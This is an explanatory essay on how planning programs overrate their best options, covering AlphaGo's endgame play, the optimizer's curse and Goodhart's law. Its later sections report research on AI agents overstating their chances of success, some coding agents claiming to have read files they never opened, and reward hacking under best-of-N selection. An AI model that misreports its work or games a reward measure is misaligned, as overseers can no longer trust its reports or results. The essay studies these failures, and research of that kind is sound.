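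*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) attributes weak endgame moves by AlphaGo and its descendants to this kind of reward. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 offers less direct evidence. All five games ended in resignation, so the final margins were never counted, and claims about the points AlphaGo gave up rest mostly on commentators. Müller (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go*, a lecture given before the last game, describes AlphaGo as relaxing in game 3 once it was ahead, while keeping a safe lead. In game 1, a professional called AlphaGo's move 80 "slack". The Go programmer Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether the program was already winning and had used the move to remove a possible source of trouble. He was guessing, and commentators could misjudge AlphaGo, as several did with its move 37 in game 2.

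In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on game 5, the professional player Fan Hui gives AlphaGo's own estimate of its win probability as 56% after move 26, above 70% after move 68 and 92% at move 144. With move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that left a group of its own stones dead, but the estimate barely moved. Fan calls the choice foolish for a human seeking the best move. But he judges that AlphaGo was not behind on the whole board, and the dead stones helped it to a large profit at the bottom soon afterward. He takes the steady estimate as evidence that the program was not confused. This is weak evidence, because an estimate also stays steady when a program fails to detect a blunder, as had happened two days earlier.

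The clearest case came a year later, when AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top player. The professional commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early in the first game, according to a report by the American Go Association, but it won by only half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, explained at the press conference that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, not the margin, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

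### Game 4 and the futile threats

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4. Then Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo answered with a mistake, Hassabis reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and its estimate didn't fall sharply until move 87, according to NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). For those eight moves, AlphaGo played as if it were still the favorite, although it had already damaged its position. Müller says it needed to compromise at this stage and made things much worse by trying to keep everything. He also suggests that the search missed the danger because Lee had several threats that worked only in combination.

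AlphaGo played worse after its estimated win probability dropped. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

The formula for W explains only part of this. It predicts that a program that is behind will choose moves that add spread, such as starting a complicated fight it will probably lose. But an easily refuted threat adds almost no spread against Lee Sedol and makes the position worse. A correct win probability would fall after such threats, so AlphaGo's search must also have overrated them.

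Kierulf blames the averaging. Suppose that AlphaGo's best ordinary move wins 20% of the time. A threat leaves it with 18% if the opponent answers correctly and 90% if he plays elsewhere. If one simulation in ten has him playing elsewhere, the average is

0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 90% = 25.2%

and the threat looks better than the ordinary move. Lee answers it, and the real figure is 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a search can overrate a threat even after finding its refutation. With more simulations the search would visit the refutation more often, and the average would move toward 18%. Kierulf's own suggestion is to use *minimax* for such threats, which means assuming that the opponent gives the best reply.

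Chess programs had a related fault long before AlphaGo. Hans Berliner named it the *horizon effect* in 1973. Suppose a program searches four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and finds that it will lose a bishop on the fourth. It can first attack the enemy queen with a pawn. The opponent takes the pawn, and the loss of the bishop now comes on the sixth move, beyond the program's search. The score for this line shows a lost pawn instead of a lost bishop, so the program plays the pawn move and eventually loses both. On its next turn it may give up another pawn for the same reason.

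The chess example does not apply exactly to AlphaGo, which had no fixed search depth and played some of its simulations out to the end of the game. But AlphaGo searched some lines far more thoroughly than others. Making a threat that the opponent must answer delays a bad outcome by two moves, and fewer simulations may reach it. It is unclear how much this contributed to moves 87 and 161.

AlphaGo probably lost the game because of a wrong estimate, not because of the threats. According to an account of AlphaGo published by O'Reilly, DeepMind's Aja Huang said in June 2016 that the team had patched the weakness and that the program would now keep Black's advantage after Lee's move 78. If Huang is right, AlphaGo, which was playing Black, could still have won at that point. The objective and the averaging explain why it played so strangely afterwards.

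### Putting points back into the objective

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains why maximizing expected score instead of win probability would weaken a program's play. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 60 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. Their expected margins are +0.4 and +1.5, so a score-maximizing program plays the second and usually loses. With perfect foresight the two objectives would not conflict, because the move that secures the highest score wins whenever any move does, but programs without it need an objective between the two.

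When Kierulf's program SmartGo is far behind, it changes the komi internally and searches as if it had enough extra points to have a good chance of winning. This leads it to play for a respectable loss, and it can still recover if the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf thought this would work poorly in AlphaGo, whose value network was trained to predict the winner but not the margin.

SAI, the program by Morandin and colleagues, has a network that learns both. For each position s it estimates two numbers, α and β, and models the chance of winning with x bonus points as

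σₛ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Leaving komi aside, α is the expected lead in points, and β is higher when the network's estimate of that lead is more certain. Learning both values required examples at many values of komi, so SAI started extra training games from about 2% of the positions it reached, with komi reset to give both sides roughly equal chances.

Suppose that β is 1 and SAI can choose between a move that keeps a lead of 12 points and one that leaves a lead of 10. Its chances of winning are 99.9994% and 99.9955%, which no realistic search could tell apart. If SAI subtracts 12 points from its score in both cases, the chances become 50% and 12%. A setting determines how far SAI shifts the score. At one extreme it uses the ordinary win probability, and at the other it treats every position as even and tries to gain every point it can. The shifted probability understates the chance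 of winning when SAI is ahead and overstates it when SAI is behind, so it is useful for choosing a move but would mislead anyone who read it as a forecast.

On a small board of 9 by 9 lines, SAI beat a professional player and, despite a substantial handicap, a player of professional level. It made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, an open-source program built on DeepMind's published methods. These results do not show how well the method works on the full board.

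KataGo, the program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), keeps the reward for winning and adds a smaller one for points. For a final margin x, the search maximizes the expected value of

sign(x) + c · f((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, f is an S-shaped function that flattens out far from zero, x₀ sets the margin around which points count most, b sets how quickly the curve flattens, and c is the weight. The paper's example uses c = 0.5, b = 19 and x₀ = 0. If f(y) is (2/π) arctan y, winning by 15 points instead of 5 then adds 0.13, equivalent to 6.5 percentage points of win probability. Winning by 60 instead of 50 adds only about 0.02, or 1 percentage point. The formula therefore rewards KataGo for taking likely points near x₀ but adds little for pursuing an improbable, very large win.

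Because of the score term, KataGo will also sometimes accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for points. The paper presents the term as useful for handicap games and for people who use the program to analyze their own games, not as a way to win more often. Without it, recommendations in a game that is already 99.9% won would be nearly arbitrary, and someone reviewing the game would learn little from them.

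### When only winning matters

A tournament player may object that none of this needed fixing. Half a point wins the game, so a program that gives up even a little of its chance of winning for a bigger score has the wrong objective. AlphaGo's results support this view. It beat both champions, and it could still win against weaker opponents after starting behind. When Silver and colleagues gave three other leading programs four free moves, AlphaGo won between 77% and 99% of the games.

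The objection is correct if two conditions hold. The first is that neither the margin of victory nor the cost of winning matters. That is true of a Go game between professionals and of few things outside games. A company that is 90% likely to win a lawsuit might reach 90.1% by spending another $1 million. A program that maximizes win probability would recommend spending it, but the expense makes sense only if winning is worth at least $1 billion. A political campaign that plans from simulated elections, as Hillary Clinton's did in 2016, cares most about winning, but a larger win may bring more of the party's candidates into office. SAI's bonus points and KataGo's score term give the margin some weight, but neither accounts for a cost such as legal fees, which would need its own term or constraint.

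The second condition is that the estimate must be accurate enough for the program to need no safety margin. Of the two earlier plans for a side that is ahead, the program picks the one with mean +3 and spread 4 over the one with mean +5 and spread 10. If the model overrates both margins by 3 points, the means are really 0 and +2 and the win probabilities are 50% and 58%, so the program has picked the worse plan. Any overestimate of more than about 1.7 points reverses the order. An error that is equally likely to be too high or too low can also reverse it. If both plans share such an error, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the win probabilities are 61% and 64%.

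In principle, a correct estimate of win probability would already include such doubts, so the fault lies with the estimate. Near the end of a Go game, when the program can count the remaining points almost exactly, a half-point lead may be safe enough, and the win over Ke Jie was hardly at risk. But in the middle of game 4 the estimate was badly wrong, and the program could not allow for an error it had not detected.

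A program that is far ahead also loses little win probability by giving up margin for extra safety. In the earlier example, a point of margin at 99.9% was worth about 0.03 percentage points of win probability. A designer can rank plans by win probability when they differ by more than the estimate's likely error, and by margin or cost when they don't. The likely error has to include the model's mistakes, because the standard error covers only sampling noise. With 10,000 independent simulations, a win probability of 70% has a standard error of less than half a percentage point, which would have given no warning at move 79.

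## Why the stated score of the best plan is too good to be true

A program that scores plans by simulation can give the same plan a different score each time, even if its model is perfect. Suppose it tries every plan in 25 simulated runs and reports the share that succeed. For a plan with a true 50% chance of success, the standard error of that score is √(0.5 × 0.5/25), or 10 percentage points. The score is as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors roughly cancel out across all the plans. But the program recommends the plan with the highest score, and that score tends to be too high because a plan is more likely to rank first if its score is an overestimate.

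Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate what each of a client's options is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They define an option's true value as what the analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The *optimizer's curse* is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repeats of the study.

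### Unbiased estimates and disappointing winners

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Let μ be an option's true value and V its estimate. Option i has the highest estimate, and option j is truly the best. Then

Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of j is unbiased. The left-hand side is the amount by which the recommended option's score overstates its value, so that amount averages zero or more, and more than zero whenever the errors have some chance of putting a worse option on top. The proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or to be independent.

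Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the client should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. With 10 options, the average rises to 1.54. For n options, the chance that all the estimates fall below a value v is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the chance that a single estimate does. With 100 options, the highest estimate therefore exceeds 2.46 half the time, and it averages about 2.5.

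Equal options are the worst case, because even a perfect study could not pick a winner among them. If the three true values are −Δ, 0 and +Δ, the best option wins more often on merit, and the disappointment shrinks:

| Gap between neighboring values (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
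| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Their original paper made the curse look much milder because of an error in the simulation, and gave the disappointment at a gap of 1 as 0.22.

The last column shows that the winner can have an inflated score and still be the best option. At a gap of 1, the winning score is too high by half a standard deviation on average, yet it belongs to the best option 73% of the time. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in a blog post also called *The optimizer’s curse*. The optimizer’s decisions may be sound, but it is a mistake to believe its estimate of their results. An inflated score is therefore no reason to prefer the runner-up, whose score is probably inflated too. The inflation matters when someone compares the winner with an option outside the search, such as the plan already in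 place, or decides how much money to stake on the winner.

### A hundred plans

Suppose a program considers a hundred plans whose true chances of success average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. It scores each plan by its success rate in 25 simulated runs, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 25 + 100 = 125 and a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The highest of a hundred scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at about 78%.

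Only 25 of the 125 units of variance come from real differences between the plans, so on average a fifth of any plan's lead over the others is real. The top plan leads by 28 points, which puts its true chance about 5.6 points above the average, at about 56%.

Picking the top-scoring plan still helps. It gives the operator a 56% chance of success, compared with 50% for a random pick, and the top plan is better than average about nine times out of ten. But if the operator already has a plan that works 60% of the time, switching to the recommended one lowers the chance of success by 4 points, even though its stated score makes it look 18 points better.

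| Plans | Simulated runs per plan | Score of the top plan | Its true chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25 | 67% | 53% |
| 100 | 25 | 78% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 86% | 57% |
| 100 | 100 | 68% | 59% |
| 100 | 400 | 64% | 61% |

Searching ten times as many plans raises the top score by 8 points but raises the chosen plan's true chance of success by less than 2. Simulating each plan four times as often lowers the top score by 10 points but leads to a better plan. An operator who went by the score would choose a search that tests a thousand plans 25 times each (25,000 runs) over one that tests a hundred plans 100 times each (10,000 runs), even though the second search finds the better plan.

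### Correcting the score

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each score with what one would have expected before seeing it. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains their method to a general audience, quotes them on the central idea, which is to "treat the results of the analysis as uncertain". Suppose true values are normally distributed around m with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e. Bayes' rule then gives the expected true value of a plan with score V as

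m + (V − m) · s²/(s² + e²)

In the example, the weight s²/(s² + e²) is 25/125, or 0.2. A score of 78% therefore becomes 50% + 0.2 × 28 points, or 56%.

Choosing the plan with the highest corrected score does not start the problem again, though one reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it would, since the correction only produces a new batch of estimates. The two kinds of estimate are unbiased in different senses. The original scores average 50% among plans whose true chance is 50%, while the true chances average 56% among plans that score 78%, so 56% is the corrected figure for those plans. The operator knows the scores but not the true chances, so the corrected figure is the relevant one. Picking the highest corrected figure uses no information beyond the scores, which the correction has already taken into account.

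If every plan's score is equally noisy, the correction lowers the top scores but doesn't change the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, it can change the ranking. Suppose a plan scores 70% in 100 simulated runs. Its noise is only 5 points, so its weight is 25/50 and its corrected chance is 60%. This makes it a better choice than the plan that scored 78% in 25 runs.

So a correct prior removes the curse, as defenders of optimization sometimes object, but someone has to supply it. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions would come from. They can be partly estimated from the scores themselves. The average of the hundred scores estimates m, the number of simulated runs gives the noise, and subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores leaves s², the variance of the true chances. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a more elaborate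 model of this type for sets of experiments, with a separate degree of shrinkage for each experiment. Estimates from only a hundred plans are rough, because the variance of the scores is uncertain by about 18 units either way. The estimate of s² could easily come out at 7 or 43 instead of 25, which would make the corrected chance 52% or 58%. Both are much closer to the truth than 78%.

An assumed prior can do worse. With s set at 10 points instead of 5, the weight becomes one half and the corrected score is 64%, which is still 8 points too high. The correction can also lower a good plan's score too much. If one of the hundred is a new kind of plan that really succeeds 80% of the time, the formula will treat most of its lead as luck and mark it down to about 56%, because a bell curve with a spread of 5 points makes such a plan very unlikely.

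Ben-Haim suggests a method that doesn't need a prior. The decision maker sets a lowest acceptable value, then picks the plan whose score could be too high by the largest multiple of its likely error and still meet that value. If 50% is acceptable, the plan with 78% and 10 points of noise can be too high by 2.8 times its noise, and the plan with 70% and 5 points of noise by 4 times, so the second plan wins. If the decision maker insists on more than 62%, the order reverses. The method chooses a plan but doesn't estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies corrections for randomized experiments, also concludes that the best correction depends on what the decision maker is trying to achieve.

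Testing the winner again is a simpler way to find out how good it is. A new set of simulated runs gives the top plan an unbiased score, as long as nobody uses that score to choose among plans. A second set of 25 runs would on average give the ordinary winner 56% and the exceptional plan 80%.

### Language models that revise their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in programs that improve themselves by trial and error. A language model starts with a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as sorting questions by type. It is shown four of its own failures and writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores all four on a small set of test items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. It repeats this for up to about 20 generations, using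 the same items throughout. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items, which had no influence on the choice.

The design and hypotheses of the main study were fixed in advance. Two small Qwen2.5 models worked on three tasks, in four combinations with eight runs each. When the program selected on 16 items, its final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The starkest result came from sorting customers' messages to a bank, where the scores of programs with 16 items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it began.

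On average, the overstatement was about as large as the theory predicts. Hu and Tang used a model much like the one behind the hundred plans, with an added term for errors shared by all candidates. For rewrites that the program accepted in the first generation, on 16 items, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1. In individual settings, the prediction was off by several points.

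Hu and Tang tested two rules that accept a rewrite only if its lead is convincing, and neither beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One was a Bayesian rule with a prior from earlier runs. The other selected on half of the items and confirmed on the other half. Compared with greedy acceptance, held-out accuracy with 16 items ended 2.1 points lower under the Bayesian rule and 1.6 points lower under the split-half rule, though both differences could be chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on the question-sorting task, where accuracy was 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger.

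One reason may be that once greedy acceptance makes a lucky rewrite the current instruction, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, but they did not isolate it as a cause. Whatever the reason, correcting each score does not necessarily lead to better choices over a long series.

Larger selection sets had mixed effects on the instructions themselves. On question sorting, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256. On school mathematics problems, no version gained more than 3.1 points.

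Newer tools have the same problem. GEPA is a program that evolves a model's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, that score showed an improvement of 38.8 points on question sorting when the real improvement was 19.2, and 18.8 points on the bank messages when the real improvement was about 1.2. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so they are not inflated in this way. When a Qwen3.5 model started from an already competent instruction, programs with 16 items appeared to gain 12.5 points on question sorting, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

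Rescoring the first and current instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, at a tenth of the cost of the search. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain. The study covers only instructions and automatically scored tasks, not agents that plan or write software, where results vary more from one run to the next. If that variation differs between candidates, Hu and Tang expect this bias to be larger there.

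### Errors that all the plans share

Hu and Tang also tried to correct the reported gains without fresh items, by shrinking each gain with a weight the program estimated from its own data. Over 151 runs, this removed most of the average overstatement. Within individual settings, though, the corrected gains were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points, because all the candidates shared the remaining error.

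Another objection to the curse is that real estimates often share errors. For example, the estimated values of several plans for developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil there is. Ben-Haim reprints a simple case from Smith and Winkler in which two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overrated that often. If the errors always coincide, the winner is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so on average the curse disappears.

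The objection is right about the average overstatement. Suppose the 10 points of noise in each plan's score combine an error of 8 points shared by all hundred plans and a separate error of 6 points for each plan (the variances, 64 and 36, again add up to 100). On average, the top plan then scores 70% and has a true chance of 58%, so the overstatement falls from 22 points to 12. The choice is also better, because the shared error moves all the scores equally and doesn't change their order.

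But about one time in six, the shared error makes all hundred scores at least 8 points too high. The error is not visible in the scores because it does not change their spread. Scoring more candidates does not remove it, and neither does a second test with the same simulator if the simulator causes the error.

### When the model itself is wrong

A planner may report a 99% chance of success after a huge number of simulated runs, all of which rest on the same assumptions about demand, weather or an opponent. The 99% is then the chance of success if the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this gap for risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. Let X be the event in question and A the statement that the argument for the estimate is sound. Then

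P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose that a plan has a stated 99% chance of success, but the planner's model is only 90% likely to be sound, and the plan has a 50% chance if it is not. The chance of success is then 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.941, or about 94%. The chance of failure rises from 1% to about 6%, and 5 of those 6 points come from the chance that the model is wrong. More simulated runs would not reduce those 5 points, and even a plan with a stated 100% chance of success would have only a 95% chance.

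Ord and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which the stated figure is too low. A report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

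Doubt about a model can move a moderate estimate in either direction. In the planner's example, a stated 50% stays at 50%, and it would rise if plans tended to do better than the model predicts. But an estimate near 0% or 100% has almost no room to become more extreme, so nearly any alternative makes it less extreme. Win probabilities in one-sided games are often in that range.

Nobody can measure the 90% exactly. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model of the case and correct calculations. If the chances of these are 98%, 95% and 97%, the argument is sound about 90% of the time. For calculations, they cite studies in which hospital staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors. Many such errors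 change nothing important, but 90% still does not seem too low for an elaborate planning model that nobody has checked against results.

A second, independent argument helps. If two models each have a 10% chance of being unsound and they fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, as a test with three language models from different companies illustrates.

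### How far AI agents overstate their chances

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files of existing software. Before the work began, another copy of each model read the task and the code and estimated the chance of success. All three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

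*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a planner is well calibrated, about 80% of the plans it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. Calibration alone does not make a planner useful, since a planner that gave every plan the average success rate would also be well calibrated. Researchers therefore also measure how well the estimates separate successes from failures, usually with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

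Kaddour and colleagues had a copy of each model review the proposed fix and estimate the chance that it was correct. The copies could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after review | AUROC before the work | AUROC after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

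Estimates made after seeing the finished work were no better at separating good fixes from bad ones than those made beforehand, and may have been worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, and the main risk was correctly identified. The estimate rose to 82% after the reviewer saw a plausible fix, but the fix failed.

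Newer models have since replaced these three, but later tests of other systems found similar results. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on tasks in a computer terminal before starting, and all of them were too optimistic. The best, GLM-5.2, overestimated by 13 points on the easier of two test sets, and the worst, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by 41 points on the harder one. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks, but only 31% of those tasks succeeded. Agents can also misreport what they have already done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that some coding agents claimed to have read files they had never opened.

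This error exists before any selection, so it is separate from the optimizer's curse, which arises when someone picks the most optimistic of many estimates. If a planner drafts fifty itineraries and keeps the one with the highest stated confidence, the curse adds to the error.

The bias is not universal, and it can change during a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. But in the programming test by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop was of little use for spotting failures, because it was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, Schwarz (2026) describes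 rare cases of excessive caution in forecasting agents, including Claude Opus 4.6.

Some evidence supports two remedies. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced the average gap between stated and observed success rates from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes about equally. A simple recalibration, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to past results, reduced the gap to 1 point. But a rising curve leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it cannot help anyone pick the better of two fixes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence is somewhat useful for ranking but needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability.

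The other remedy is to train the model on outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a small Qwen model that stated its confidence c at every step of a task and received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, so exaggerating lowers it. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to less than 12.

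Hathidara then found that the model could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the same task. A recommendation system needs the second ability, because it compares plans for one task. An agent can be well calibrated over a mixture of tasks just by giving low estimates for hard tasks and high estimates for easy ones. Its estimates for fifty plans to do the same task may still differ mostly because of noise, and in that case the highest estimate will again be too high.

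A calibration record should therefore cover the plans that the system actually recommended, with each plan's score and outcome. Such a record captures the combined effects of selection, a wrong model and overconfidence. Large errors show up fairly soon. If plans rated at 78% really succeed 56% of the time, about 20 outcomes will show the difference. Telling a true success rate of 99% from one of 94% takes roughly 90 outcomes, and nobody will have that many for plans that a company or a government carries out once a year.

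## How a wide search finds the model's mistakes

Running more simulations does not correct a mistake in the model itself. If the model overrates only one kind of plan, those plans move up the ranking. A narrow search may never find such a plan, but a wide one probably will, and the system will then recommend it.

A shop has sold a product at prices between $4 and $6. It sold 100 a week at $4 and ten fewer for every extra dollar, so its model predicts sales of 140 − 10p at a price of p dollars, and revenue of p(140 − 10p). Predicted revenue is $400 at $4 and $480 at $6, and it peaks at $490 when the price is $7. But a rival across the street sells the same product for $6.50, so at $7 the shop would sell almost nothing. The shop's records don't show this because it has never charged more than $6. Another year of sales between $4 and $6 would make the estimate of the slope more exact, but the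 program would still recommend $7.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart first stated Goodhart's law in 1975, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished.

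In the *regressional* variant, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so part of every top score is error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a tall team but not the best one. In the *extremal* variant, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values, as happens with the shop's model at $7. In the *causal* variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the measure doesn't cause the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but a program that selects long answers may get longer ones that are no more informative. In the *adversarial* variant, somebody manipulates the measure for their own purposes, like a seller who buys fake reviews to climb a ranking.

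The regressional variant causes the optimizer's curse, and *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. That correction relies on how scores and true values relate among ordinary plans, and in the extremal variant this relation changes for extreme plans. The shop could lower its $490 prediction to the average revenue from its past prices and still be wrong by hundreds of dollars. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It also says extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they can start suddenly as a system gets more powerful.

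Extrapolation sometimes works. If the rival had charged $9, then $7 would have been an excellent price, and the shop would never have found it within its old range. But the model recommends $7 in both cases.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

In best-of-N selection, a planner keeps the highest-rated of N independent drafts. This method is convenient for studying how a wide search finds the model's mistakes, because N measures how wide the search is.

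Suppose 99% of drafts are ordinary, with a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the scoring program rates these drafts perfectly. The other 1% contain a flaw that makes them worthless, but the scoring program scores them above 100. If none of the N drafts is flawed, which happens with probability 0.99ᴺ, the best one has an average quality of 100 × N/(N + 1). If any draft is flawed, the planner picks a flawed one.

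| Drafts (N) | Chance that the pick is flawed | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 5 | 5% | 79 |
| 10 | 10% | 82 |
| 30 | 26% | 72 |
| 75 | 53% | 46 |
| 300 | 95% | 5 |

The average score rises with every row of the table, but true quality peaks at about ten drafts. With 75 drafts, the planner does worse than if it had kept its first one. If only one draft in 10,000 were flawed, quality would peak later, at about 100 drafts, and its average would reach 98.

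Language models show the same rise and fall. A *reward model* is a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and developers often use one to rate drafts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one fixed reward model as the true measure of quality, trained other models to imitate its preferences, and used these imitations to pick one answer from N. As N grew, the fixed model's scores for the chosen answers rose and then fell.

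Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that explains why. Let u be a draft's percentile when drafts are ranked by score, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of drafts at that percentile. The average quality of the best of N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du

The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winning draft's percentile u, and it concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. A scoring program can therefore rank the other 99% perfectly, do well on any test that averages over all drafts, and still select bad ones.

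Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that average quality changes direction at most once as N increases. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't show that a decline is inevitable, because it allows steady improvement.

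The theorem is also too general, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that only drafts between the 90th and 99th percentiles and those in the top 0.01% are good. The chance of picking a good draft rises to about 71% at N = 25, falls below 6% at N = 500 and climbs again toward 100% as N grows. The missing condition follows from a theorem by Gui and colleagues, who show that V(N) can have no more turning points than Q(u). If quality has only one turning point as the score rises, a developer can stop at the first N where an extra draft no longer helps. Finding that N requires knowing the true quality of some drafts.

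### Which errors make quality fall

In the last section's example of a hundred plans, the top plan's true chance of success kept rising as the program searched more plans, but its score rose much faster. The noise was roughly normally distributed, and normal errors are relatively harmless because very large ones are so rare.

Suppose each plan is worth either 0 or 1, and its score is its worth plus an error. If a plan scores 6, either it is worth 1 and the error was 5, or it is worth 0 and the error was 6. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so the high score is strong evidence that the plan is good. If the errors instead have a *heavy tail*, with a likelihood inversely proportional to the cube of their size, an error of 5 is only 1.7 times as likely as an error of 6. For a plan that scores 100, an error of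 99 is only 1.03 times as likely as an error of 100, so the error must be huge and the score is almost no evidence of whether the plan is good.

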